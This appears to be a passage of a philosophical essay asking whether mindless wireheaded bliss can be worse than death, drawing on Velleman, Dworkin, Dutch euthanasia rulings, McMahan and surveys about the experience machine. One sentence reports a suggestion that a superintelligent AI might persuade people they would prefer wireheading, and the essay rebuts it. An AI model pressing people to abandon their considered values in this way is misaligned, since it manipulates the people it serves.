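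The remaining claim in the reply is that it is bad in itself to be a once-thinking person who is now mindlessly happy. Some people find this obvious, and none of these cases refutes them. But the bad must be large to make the woman's life worse than death. If it counts again each year, it must exceed 6 every year. If it counts only once, it must exceed 6 × 40 = 240, and it would have to be larger still if she were going to live longer. Mindless contentment would be worse than death with a bad of only just over 1 a year. So a critic who thinks that intense bliss is worse than death should usually think that Nagel's injured man is even worse off.

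### A pleasant last chapter

All of these sums assume that a life is worth the total of its years. J. David Velleman denies this in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares two lives that could contain the same total of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation, goes through years of struggle, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in a miserable old age. Velleman expects most people to think the first life is better.

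Velleman's explanation is that events get part of their value from their place in the story of a life, not that later years count for more. A politician might not care whether he had ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties, but he would care if he learned that the early success would come before a sudden decline, or that the late success would reward a long struggle. If he struggles for years and then wins an election, his efforts have achieved something. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, he may be just as happy from day to day, but his efforts turn out to have been pointless. Velleman thinks that some turns in a story may be so bad that no amount of momentary well-being can make up for them.

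He applies this to death, arguing that deciding when to die is more like deciding how to end a story than deciding when to cash in one's chips. A patient can therefore rationally accept death even if a few more good weeks or months lie ahead. The critic of wireheading can extend this from weeks to decades. If the woman dies tonight, her story ends too soon, but if she takes the device, it ends with forty pleasant but pointless years, which might make her whole life worse.

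This argument avoids the problem of infants and animals, since babies have hardly any story to spoil. Velleman says in a note that if someone were kept half-conscious and inactive from birth to death, their life would have almost no story, so it would be worth only the sum of its good and bad moments. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that someone bred for mindless bliss would be better off dead.

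Velleman's discussion of cows may also help the critic. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, and so can't care about having two good days rather than one. He concludes that its good moments are good for it when they happen but don't add up to anything. After the operation, the woman may be in the same position. If her moments of bliss don't add up either, there is no total of 240 to set against the damage to her story. Only the woman as she is tonight, before the operation, can care about her life as a whole, and she may care very much about how it ends.

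But the argument needs more than the general idea that the shape of a life matters. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, describes the basic hypothesis as the claim that lives are better when momentary well-being slopes upwards, and asks what best explains it. The slope alone won't settle the woman's case, because its direction depends on how bliss compares with ordinary life. If bliss is worth 6 a year and ordinary life 10, her life slopes downwards. A hedonist who puts bliss at 20 and ordinary life at 5 would say that it slopes upwards. The critic therefore has to appeal to the meaning of the last part of her life.

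For the critic's argument to work, the years of bliss must also damage the woman's story more than a death at 40 would. Velleman himself says that a premature death can spoil the story of a person's life. The woman will fail to reach whatever she was working towards either way, so the critic can count only the further damage done by the bliss. The politician's lottery win makes his earlier struggles superfluous, but he is surely no worse off than if he had died on the day of the draw. A long, dull retirement doesn't usually ruin a good career either. Perhaps forty years of bliss would add nothing to the woman's story without making it worse.

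Some philosophers reject the appeal to stories. Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, thinks that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience, and the woman won't experience her bliss as a bad ending. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life is only as good as its moments, but tries to count relationships and narrative as part of each moment's value. On such a view, bliss at the end of a thoughtful life might be worth less than the same bliss elsewhere. But it would be worse than death only if its moments were worth less than nothing, so the critic would again need a positive bad that outweighs the pleasure.

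If Velleman is right and the last chapter of her life is that bad, the woman still has a reason to take the device. He thinks people have two kinds of interest, one in having a good life and one in being well off at each moment, and that the first doesn't automatically override the second. Dying tonight might give her the better life story, but in the chair she would be well off every day for forty years.

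## Whose wishes count, and whether the person survives

Most people who would rather die than sit in the surgeon's chair just don't want to live like that, and have never thought about positive bads. But once the device is running, the woman will no longer wish to avoid that life. Any desire she has left will be for the pleasure to continue, and if her mind is too empty even for that, she will have no view.

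While she can choose for herself, nobody else has to decide which of her wishes matter. Suppose the surgeon operates without asking her, and this device, unlike the original one, has an off switch. The next morning a nurse finds her smiling in the chair, with a signed note in her pocket that says, "If anyone ever does this to me, please kill me painlessly." The nurse might follow the note out of respect for the woman's decision, just as doctors let patients refuse treatment that would help them. To show that forty years of bliss are worse for her than death, we would also have to argue that killing her would do her some good.

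### Which desires count

A desire theorist can argue exactly that, depending on which desires count. Suppose that tonight the woman's aversion to the chair is 100 units stronger than her aversion to death, and that in the chair she will desire more pleasure, and fulfilling that desire will be worth 6 units a year. Her wish to see her children grow up does not affect the comparison, because neither option fulfils it.

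If only the desires she has before the operation count, the device is 100 worse for her than death. If all her desires count, whenever she has them, she loses 100 and gains 6 × 40 = 240, so the device is 140 better than death. A desire theorist could resist this result by giving priority to her desires about her life as a whole, which is the usual response to Parfit's addictive drug case. If a desire counts only while she has it, her aversion never matters, because it will be gone by the time she is in the chair tomorrow. The device is then 240 better than death, or equal to it if she has no desires left.

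The woman's aversion to the chair may still count after she loses it, though it can seem strange to count a desire that nobody has any more. A boy of eight may be determined never to kiss anyone, but at twenty he has no reason to keep to that, because he has changed his mind. The woman will lose her aversion only because she will lose the ability to have it, and we don't think that people's desires stop mattering when they fall into a dreamless sleep. Many desires also depend on our continuing to have them. Someone who plans to go swimming on Saturday assumes that she will still feel like it then. The woman's aversion doesn't depend on her continuing to have it, because turning into someone who doesn't mind the chair is part of what she dreads.

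Her later desire also conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to. A baby drinking milk wants the milk to continue but has no opinion about whether life is better than death. The woman in the chair would have to understand that she could die in order to prefer bliss to death, and she understands almost nothing, so only the woman before the operation has compared the two.

Some desire theorists ask instead what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what the bliss feels like. This is hard to answer because learning how it feels might also change her values.

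### Margo

The closest real cases are people with dementia who seem happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her noticed that she enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day. The student wrote that her decline had left her "carefree, always cheerful". *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, which quotes this description, points out that Dworkin leaves out the early stages of her illness, which may have been full of confusion and fear.

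Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed an advance directive years earlier, when her mind was sound. This document gave instructions for her care in case she could no longer decide, and it asked doctors not to treat her for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Directives like this were easier to defend in the cases they were first meant for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, lawyers developed them for conditions such as a permanent vegetative state, in which the patient has no present interests that could conflict with the earlier ones. Such a patient is in state (e), unconscious survival, but Margo is conscious and enjoys her days, so she has present interests that could conflict with her earlier ones.

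Dworkin thought that following the directive would respect Margo's autonomy and serve her interests. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in having the things one values become real. An experiential interest ends when the person stops enjoying the thing, so there is no point in giving an adult dolls because she loved them as a child. But if a sailor has a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat, it still makes sense to look after the boat for his sake after he dies. Similarly, Dworkin argued, Margo still has a critical interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia, even though she can no longer understand it. He considered critical interests the most important ones a person has, but he allowed that doctors might have other reasons to treat someone who plainly enjoys her life.

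If Dworkin is right, forty years of bliss could satisfy the woman's experiential interests completely and still be bad for her, because they would go against what she cares about most. This would give someone who prefers death to such bliss the positive bad their view needs, but only for people whose values conflict with that life. A man who had always dreamed of the surgeon's device would have a critical interest in getting it.

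Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It is too late to do anything for the woman Margo used to be, and the patient her doctor now sees likes being alive. Dworkin's example of the sailor is meant to answer this, since people can satisfy a past interest now. But looking after the boat does not harm the dead sailor, while following the directive would deprive Margo of the rest of a life she enjoys.

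Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin underestimates what people with dementia can still do. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she argues that they can still form critical interests and have not lost the capacity for autonomy. She explains in her encyclopedia entry that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care deeply about her family, or about helping other people, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values. Someone else can help her do that. Jaworska argues that a patient's present interests should guide her care as long as she still values anything.

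Jaworska's argument may protect Margo, but it doesn't protect the woman in the chair, who has feelings and perhaps one simple desire but no values. Seana Shiffrin makes a similar argument. She thinks autonomy matters partly because it lets people control their experiences by making choices, which even a very confused patient can do. The woman makes no choices, so Shiffrin's argument doesn't protect her either. Dresser's argument does apply to her, because it requires only that she have a present life that is good for her.

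Another of Jaworska's arguments, about patients who no longer count as persons, could apply to the woman. Jaworska argues that such a patient's present interest in staying alive should outweigh a weak earlier wish to die, perhaps one based on not wanting to complicate relations with relatives she hardly cared about. Jaworska extends this to more serious wishes about the story of one's life, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a successful life. This also bears on Velleman's worry about a bad last chapter, though forty years is much longer than most people live with dementia.

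### What Dutch law requires

Dutch law allows doctors to perform euthanasia on the basis of an earlier written request, so the Netherlands has had to decide what to do with such directives. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes the case that led to the country's main ruling. A woman with Alzheimer's had watched her mother spend years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. She later changed this to say she wanted it when she considered the time right.

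By the time she entered a nursing home, she could no longer make the decision. When the doctor asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that it was not yet bad enough. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The 74-year-old woke up and tried to sit up during the injection, and her family helped hold her down. The doctor later said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she didn't want euthanasia, because the dementia had made such statements meaningless.

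This was the first criminal prosecution under the country's 2002 euthanasia law. A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, but a criminal court found that she had acted with due care. In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) let the criminal court's decision stand. It held that a doctor may follow a written request after a patient with advanced dementia has lost the ability to express her will, if the request covers that situation. The doctor may also interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended. But if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition isn't the one she described, the doctor may not be able to follow the request.

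The court also required that the patient be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Usually this means physical suffering from another illness, but advanced dementia can be enough if the patient shows signs of suffering unbearably from it. A happy patient doesn't meet this requirement, whatever she wrote ten years ago, and neither would the woman in the chair. The ruling concerns killing patients rather than withholding treatment, so it doesn't settle whether Margo's doctors should treat her pneumonia.

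Review committees and doctors changed their guidance after the ruling. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reports that the committees relaxed theirs in November 2020. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government replied that the law had not changed. The Dutch medical association had advised its members not to perform euthanasia on patients they could not communicate with, but it dropped this advice in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Doctors' association changes euthanasia guidelines for 'complex cases'* (2021). The committees' new code, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), was issued in January 2026 and lists no important changes to do with written requests from people with dementia.

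Such cases remain rare. Doctors reported 499 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, and in 492 of them the patient could still make the decision, according to *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie. That year the committees judged eleven cases that relied on a written request, including some from 2024. The report states that the doctor must establish that the patient is actually suffering, not just that she is in the situation she described. In one of the cases, a woman with early-onset Alzheimer's was, unlike Margo, constantly restless and confused in a closed ward, and no medication could make her comfortable.

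Belgium may soon have to decide whether to honour an earlier request to die from a patient with dementia who now seems happy. Its law allows euthanasia on an advance request only if the person is in an irreversible coma. INTERDEM's *Changing the law on euthanasia to include dementia, or not?* reports that in December 2025 the country's bioethics committee published advice that broadly supported extending the law to people who can no longer consent. But its members disagreed about how to balance the "then self" and the "now self", for example when a man has asked to die once he no longer recognises his children, and then seems happy without remembering their names. INTERDEM also asks whether carers should refuse a steak to a lifelong vegetarian with dementia who asks for one.

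The Dutch requirement is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't evidence that contented patients are better off alive. Even if Dworkin is right about what is good for Margo, a legislature may want doctors to be very cautious, because killing is irreversible and requests are easy to misread.

### Nagel's contented man

Nagel describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man gave no prior consent, so his case raises the question of misfortune without the question of consent. Nagel asks who has suffered the misfortune. Judged only by his present state, the contented man hardly seems to have suffered one, because he has everything he wants. But the intelligent adult no longer exists in his old form, so it is hard to see how he can be suffering anything either.

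Nagel answers that there is one man, whose fortunes depend on his history and possibilities as well as his present state. His misfortune is the gap between what he is and what he was or could have been, so it doesn't have to occur in any particular unpleasant hour.

The injured man's contentment doesn't undo his loss. Nagel makes a similar point about betrayal. We feel terrible when we discover that a friend has betrayed us because betrayal is bad, and it would be odd to think betrayal is bad only because discovering it feels terrible. The injured man would be horrified if he learned what had happened to him. His inability to learn it is part of the injury, so it is a poor reason to think he has lost nothing.

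If a drug could restore the man's mind, most of us would want him to have it for his own sake, even though he is happy and would face years of lost time. Hershenov (2016) argues that Dworkin can't explain why a patient with dementia has an interest in being cured. In Hershenov's view, the patient's earlier critical interests don't survive the destruction of her brain, and her present experiential interests don't include getting her mind back. Dworkin would deny that the critical interests disappear. Nagel's account explains the value of a cure more simply, because the injured man's possibilities include being well again.

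But if no cure exists, the man's loss is no reason to kill him, because death would not restore his adult life and would end his meals and naps.

### Can she be mistaken about not wanting it?

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human values, describes an argument with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real discovery couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Each man's attitude surprised the other.

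Yudkowsky argues that the things we enjoy can matter to us apart from the enjoyment. If he takes an ibuprofen so that he can finish a blog post, he values the relief from his headache, but it may not be his main reason for taking the pill. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result we care about, not just that it is involved in all our choices or even that it is the most important result of each one.

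He also thinks happiness matters. He would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody saw them. He places full value on a discovery only when it is real and someone takes joy in it. He says he would refuse to enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated, so his objection isn't that knowing the truth would make him unhappy.

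This explains why he doesn't want to become "a pleasure center in a vat", which he calls a waste of humanity's potential. But a waste of potential need not be worse than death, and if *full* value requires both joy and a real discovery, joy alone may still have some value.

Stock could reply that Yudkowsky would change his mind if he took the pill. In another online discussion, Wei Dai similarly suggested that a superintelligent AI acting in our interests might tell us we would prefer to be wireheaded if we knew what it felt like. Kaj Sotala replied in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*. His post first attributed to Dai the cruder argument that our wireheaded selves would want to stay that way, which Sotala had used himself but no longer thought worked. He later corrected the attribution.

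His main point relies on the difference between liking and wanting. A device could make someone want nothing else, but it could also make her indifferent to whether the pleasure continued, or even let her enjoy every minute while wanting it to stop. What she wants afterwards depends on the device's design, so her later wish to continue is an effect of the stimulation and not evidence of what she wanted all along.

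Other readers objected that Sotala's view makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone refuses to try sushi, gives in to a friend's nagging, and ends up eating it every week. It seems natural to say that he was wrong about not wanting sushi. The best reply is that he probably wanted tasty food all along and had a false belief about sushi. By contrast, if someone tricks a vegetarian who refuses beef on principle into eating a steak and he loves it, he hasn't learned that his principle was wrong, because he never claimed that beef tasted bad.

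The woman may be like either of these people. If she refuses the chair because she imagines that bliss would become boring after a week, she is mistaken about the facts, and better information could change her mind. If she refuses because she wants to be able to think and love, reports of how good it feels don't address her objection, since she already grants that it would feel wonderful. Sotala makes the same point about the AI's advice. A memory of the bliss would only give him what he already knew in a new format, unless it also changed what motivated him.

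Dai's supporters can say that "wonderful" is just a word to someone who has never felt anything like it. That seems right, and it weakens any refusal that rests partly on a guess about how good bliss could be. One way to find out how good it is would be to let people spend a week in the chair, restore their minds, and ask them once the craving had worn off. But if they were mindless for that week, they might remember very little of it.

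Another reply in the discussion was that no sharp line separates wireheading from an ordinary improvement in mood. Most people would accept a slightly happier brain, then another small improvement, and someone one step away from total bliss might see clearly that the last step was worth taking. This argument is weaker than it looks, because each step changes the person who judges the next one. A man can go from one drink to ten through choices that each seemed sensible at the time, and still have been right at the start of the evening not to want ten.

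A later endorsement is evidence that a state is good only if the person would withhold it if the state were bad. The woman's endorsement fails this test, because a current that made her want more would make her endorse the state whether or not she enjoyed it. Her refusal tonight isn't perfectly reliable either, since disgust or a fear of surgery could cause it. But she can check that refusal for errors and discuss it with her friends, neither of which she could do in the chair. That is a good reason to give her present wishes more authority. It doesn't show that she would be worse off in bliss than dead, because people can think carefully and still want something that isn't best for them.

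### Whether anyone is left

So far we have assumed that the woman will still exist tomorrow. She may not, according to psychological accounts of personal identity, which hold that someone survives only if enough of her memories, intentions, beliefs and character carry over. Ordinary people change a great deal between twenty and sixty, but gradually, so that each day is closely connected with the next. The surgeon will break nearly all of these connections in one morning.

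If this ends her existence, the device and the painless death are equally bad for her, because both take away everything after tonight. The forty years of bliss still happen, but to someone else, or to a conscious creature that isn't a person at all. They can't be good for the woman, or bad for her in the way her own later suffering would be. People who say wireheading is simply death therefore can't also say it is worse than death for the same person.

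She could still care about what happens to the creature in the chair, just as she could hate the idea of someone putting her corpse on display. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that a person who turns into a nonperson has something like a property right over what is left. That would allow the nurse to follow the note even if the woman no longer existed. But a corpse has no interests, and this creature is enjoying itself, so the comparison needs more defence than it has received.

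David DeGrazia points out that losing the abilities of a person needn't mean ceasing to exist. Perhaps we are fundamentally conscious minds, and being a person is a stage we go through, like being a teenager. On bodily accounts of identity, it is even clearer that the woman survives and that the pleasure is hers, because the same living human body sits in the chair with the same brain.

A thought experiment in the style of the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests that most of us believe something like this. Suppose the surgeon tells the woman that he will still wipe her mind tomorrow, but will then give her forty years of agony instead of bliss. She would be terrified, and knowing that she would have forgotten her own name by then would not comfort her much. If she would fear the agony for her own sake, she apparently expects to be there to feel it, and if she is right, she would also be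 there to feel the bliss.

### Weak ties to the future

Jeff McMahan takes a position between these two in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He accepts that the same individual can survive severe dementia, but argues that how much it makes sense for someone to care about their own future depends on how strongly their present mind is connected to their future mind. A person's *time-relative interest* in a future benefit is the benefit's value to them when it comes, reduced to the extent that these connections are weak.

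We can write this as a multiplication:

present interest = value of the future benefit × strength of the ties

The strength runs from 0, for no connection, to 1, for the connection we have with ourselves tomorrow. McMahan gives no figures, so these are only illustrations. Suppose an ordinary year is worth 10 to the woman and a year of bliss is worth 6. Her ties to her ordinary future average 0.8, since she will change over forty years, and her ties to the woman in the chair are 0.05.

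| Option | Value over 40 years | Strength of ties | Her interest tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Mindless bliss | 240 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Death | 0 | – | 0 |

These figures help to explain why wireheading can seem as bad as dying. Measured by the value of the years, she loses 160 of the 400 that ordinary life would give her. Measured by her interests tonight, she loses 308 out of 320, or about 96 per cent of what she would lose by dying. Even someone who accepts a hedonist's estimate of bliss could agree that she should refuse to trade ordinary life for it. If bliss is worth 20 a year and ordinary life is worth 5, bliss totals 800 and ordinary life 200, but after the discount they are worth 40 and 160.

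The discount alone can't make bliss worse than death, because multiplying a positive number by 0.05 gives a smaller positive number. But it can let other considerations outweigh the bliss. Suppose the woman has what Dworkin called a critical interest in not ending her life as a mindless body, and violating it counts as a loss of 20. She holds that interest tonight, so McMahan's discount doesn't reduce it. The device is better than death by 240 − 20 = 220 without the discount, but worse by 20 − 12 = 8 with it, which gives her a reason to choose death.

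This may be the most promising defence of her preference, because it doesn't require the bliss to be bad. She needs only to care about her values now, and to feel little connection with the creature who will have the pleasure. McMahan reaches a similar conclusion about patients with severe dementia who earlier wanted to die. He thinks the wishes of the earlier, rational self should take priority, partly because that self lived the longer and more unified part of the life, and partly because he doubts the patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. His first reason is weaker for a woman of 40 who would spend another 40 years in the chair.

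However, the result depends on very weak ties, which have strange implications when the threat is agony. If the agony is worth −20 a year, the total is −800, but the discount reduces it to −40. The woman should then care far more about losing her ordinary life, which is worth 320 to her tonight, than about forty years of torture. Few people would feel that way. If she thinks the future agony deserves close to full concern, she can't give the future bliss only a twentieth of full concern, and the loss of 20 no longer decides the matter.

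DeGrazia suggests that our concern for a future self should also depend on whether we see that self as part of our own story. An objection in the encyclopedia is that this would make rational self-concern partly a matter of choice. A woman facing torture could then make it matter less just by deciding that the person tortured wasn't part of her story.

Nozick may have been speaking less literally when he wrote that plugging into the experience machine is "a kind of suicide". He argued that we want to be a certain sort of person, as well as to have certain experiences, and that someone who had floated in the tank for a long time would be an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. That description seems unfair to people on the machine, who could still react bravely to what they took to be a fire. It fits people in mindless bliss much better, because someone who never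 decides anything has no opportunity to be brave or kind.

Even if Nozick's remark is true of the woman, it gives her no reason to prefer the painless death, because death would also stop her from being brave or kind. She also can't be certain that the device would end her existence. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it would, and that otherwise she would survive to enjoy bliss worth 240. If she cares about her future in proportion to the chance that it is hers, the device is worth 0.3 × 240 = 72 to her, and death is worth 0.

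## What people say when asked

In surveys, philosophers have asked people whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, and medical researchers have asked which health conditions would be worse than dying. Both questions differ from the woman's choice, but the answers give some idea of what people care about when they reject a life.

### Would you plug in?

For *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories about an experience machine. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred to live in reality. Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in 2018, and 71 per cent of their participants refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

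About a third of Weijers's students who refused to plug in gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down or fail to deliver the pleasure. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick says that everyone else can plug in too. In the 1974 version, people come out every two years to choose new experiences, and 9 per cent of those who refused said, roughly, that coming out would be depressing. That worry is sensible, but it is irrelevant to whether reality matters in itself.

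Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people much in answering the question as posed. Guido Löhr gave several versions of the story to philosophers and laypeople, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher, for example, objected that a girlfriend would be sad. People asked about forty years of bliss would probably make similar mistakes, and some would imagine that the device breaks down or becomes boring.

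### Preferring the life one already has

Some refusals may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling in a survey, and then let them swap. Because the rewards were random, about half the students should have preferred the other one, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

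In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story to test whether the same bias affects answers about the experience machine. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. Three chose to unplug when their real life would be in a maximum security prison, and half did when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, students learned only that life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

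The prison result mainly shows that people don't want to go to prison, though it is sometimes quoted as if it applied to anyone already connected. The Monaco version is a better test of how much people value reality, because someone who cared a lot about reality should have been glad to go. But it had only 24 students, so its result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

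The philosopher Basil Smith criticised these experiments for their small, all-student samples. He also pointed out that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the person knows, so the students may have been attached to their friends and families rather than to the status quo. Smith put a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, emphasising that leaving would mean starting a new life in reality. In that study, 71 per cent said they would stay on the machine. Weijers accepts that lost relationships may explain part of De Brigard's result, but thinks status quo bias still plays a part.

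Later results suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports that 42 per cent of 140 American online workers thought they should accept a permanent place on a machine. Another 101 read the same story, but were also told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Of these, 68 per cent thought they should accept. The woman would lose the people close to her whether she chose the device or death.

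In the first of these groups, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, so this link may be due to chance. But it is plausible, because people who enjoy their lives less may have less to lose by plugging in.

Smith's more basic objection was that nobody filling in a form can feel what a person facing such a decision would feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm judgment may be more rational than one made under strong emotion. That is a good reply if we want to know what is good for people, but it doesn't help us predict what they would do.

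### A stranger called Boris

To reduce these influences further, Weijers asked students to advise a stranger named Boris. Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life on a machine without knowing it, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will forget having chosen. Of the 77 students, 54.5 per cent said he should choose the machine.

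That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's original offer. Weijers breaks the increase into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of the reader added 12, and giving the stranger a past on the machine added another 12. Only the last step directly measures status quo bias, so the bias seems to be real but accounts for less than a third of the difference.

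Rowland objected that Boris would be much happier on the machine, so people could recommend it and still think that reality is good for him in itself. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people online, 73 of whom said he should choose reality.

A hedonist should have said the two lives were equally good, but the form didn't offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said the lives were equally good. Hedonists who had to choose at random should also have split about evenly between the two answers. These replies seem fairly convincing, though some people may have invented a reason after choosing.

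A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still advise Boris to choose reality, because he would lose no pleasure and there is a small chance that reality is worth something. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much people value reality. Together, the two studies suggest that most people value it to some degree, and that about half would give it up on someone else's behalf in return for a much more enjoyable life.

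Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill instead of the machine, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill makes people feel wonderful without changing what they see and hear, so it produces something like state (a), strong pleasure with the mind otherwise intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different thought experiment, because the pill doesn't cut anyone off from reality. That difference makes the result useful here, because it suggests that some people who refuse the machine object to being cut off rather than to artificial pleasure. Still, nearly half refused the pill, even though they could have taken it and kept their friends and their minds.

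### What happens when the alternative is worse

None of these surveys asked people to choose between the machine and death. Rowland told participants that Boris would not go on living unless he chose one of the two lives, but didn't offer death as an answer.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people asked about the machine weigh what they would gain against what they would give up. If so, their answers should depend on the alternative, as they did when De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison. Most people would presumably prefer the machine to death too, but mindless bliss offers much less than the machine, so we can't assume they would also prefer mindless bliss to death.

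Status quo bias would be less of a problem in a survey about the woman, because both the device and death would end the life she has now. Some people might still choose the device because they regard staying alive as the default.

### Conditions that patients compare with death

Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked people to compare conditions with death, though not blissful ones. In 2015 and 2016, they interviewed 180 patients in the University of Pennsylvania's hospital who were at least 60 and had serious illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure. The patients rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death", through "neither better nor worse than death", to "much better than death". Rubin describes the study in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the university.

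Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) gives rounded figures for the six conditions that most patients rated no better than death, and Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* describes the results for the other four.

| Condition | Rated the same as or worse than death by |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | about 70% |
| Relying on a breathing machine | about 70% |
| Being unable to get out of bed | about 70% |
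| Being confused all the time | about 60% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | about 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | more than 50% |
| Living in a nursing home | less than 50% |
| Being at home all day | less than 25% |
| Being in moderate pain all the time | less than 25% |
| Being in a wheelchair | less than 5% (worse than death only) |

Most of the figures combine patients who rated a condition as neither better nor worse than death with patients who rated it as worse. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, slightly more than half the patients rated incontinence and reliance on a breathing machine as worse than death. The 60 per cent for constant confusion includes patients who rated it as neither better nor worse, so it doesn't show that most considered it worse.

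More than three-quarters of these patients rated constant moderate pain as better than death, and far more of them dreaded incontinence and being stuck in bed than dreaded pain. If only feelings mattered to them, we might expect constant pain to be near the top of the table. They apparently cared about dignity and independence as well as comfort, which fits the view that a life can go badly for reasons other than how it feels. But a hedonist could reply that incontinence is humiliating, and that humiliation feels terrible. CHIBE also warns that some patients may have taken "incontinence" to mean a general decline of body and mind.

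The woman in the surgeon's chair would be in at least four of these conditions at once. Machines would feed her, she would never leave the chair, she would need constant care, and she would presumably be incontinent. She would feel no embarrassment, so patients who would rather die than be incontinent because it is embarrassing have less reason to fear incontinence for her, but those who would object to it even without the embarrassment have just as much reason.

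People's explanations of their answers help separate these motives. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) presents interviews with 29 seriously ill older people living in the community. The states they considered no better than death most often involved burdening loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. In *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced* (Essel, Akweongo and colleagues, 2025), 28 people in Ghana described impaired mobility, pain, anxiety and depression as worse than death, partly because they wanted to spare themselves and their families the cost.

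Wanting to spare one's family doesn't put one's own life below the neutral level, and death ends human connections too.

It is also unclear whether patients would act on their answers. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that none of Rubin's 180 patients had limits on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records, although many were at risk of ending up in conditions they had rated no better than death. They may not have meant what they said, but they may also have hoped to recover, or their doctors may never have offered them a suitable choice.

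### Unconscious, but worse than death

People also rate the permanent vegetative state as worse than death. Patients in this state breathe on their own and are sometimes awake, but by definition they are not aware of themselves or their surroundings. According to *Attitudes Towards End-of-Life Decisions and the Subjective Concepts of Consciousness*, Jennett reported that nearly 90 per cent of people considered it worse than death. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* cites several studies from different cultures with similar results, even among doctors.

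This is puzzling if Nagel was right that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and dying after twenty years in a coma. The survey answers evidently reflect something besides what the patient experiences.

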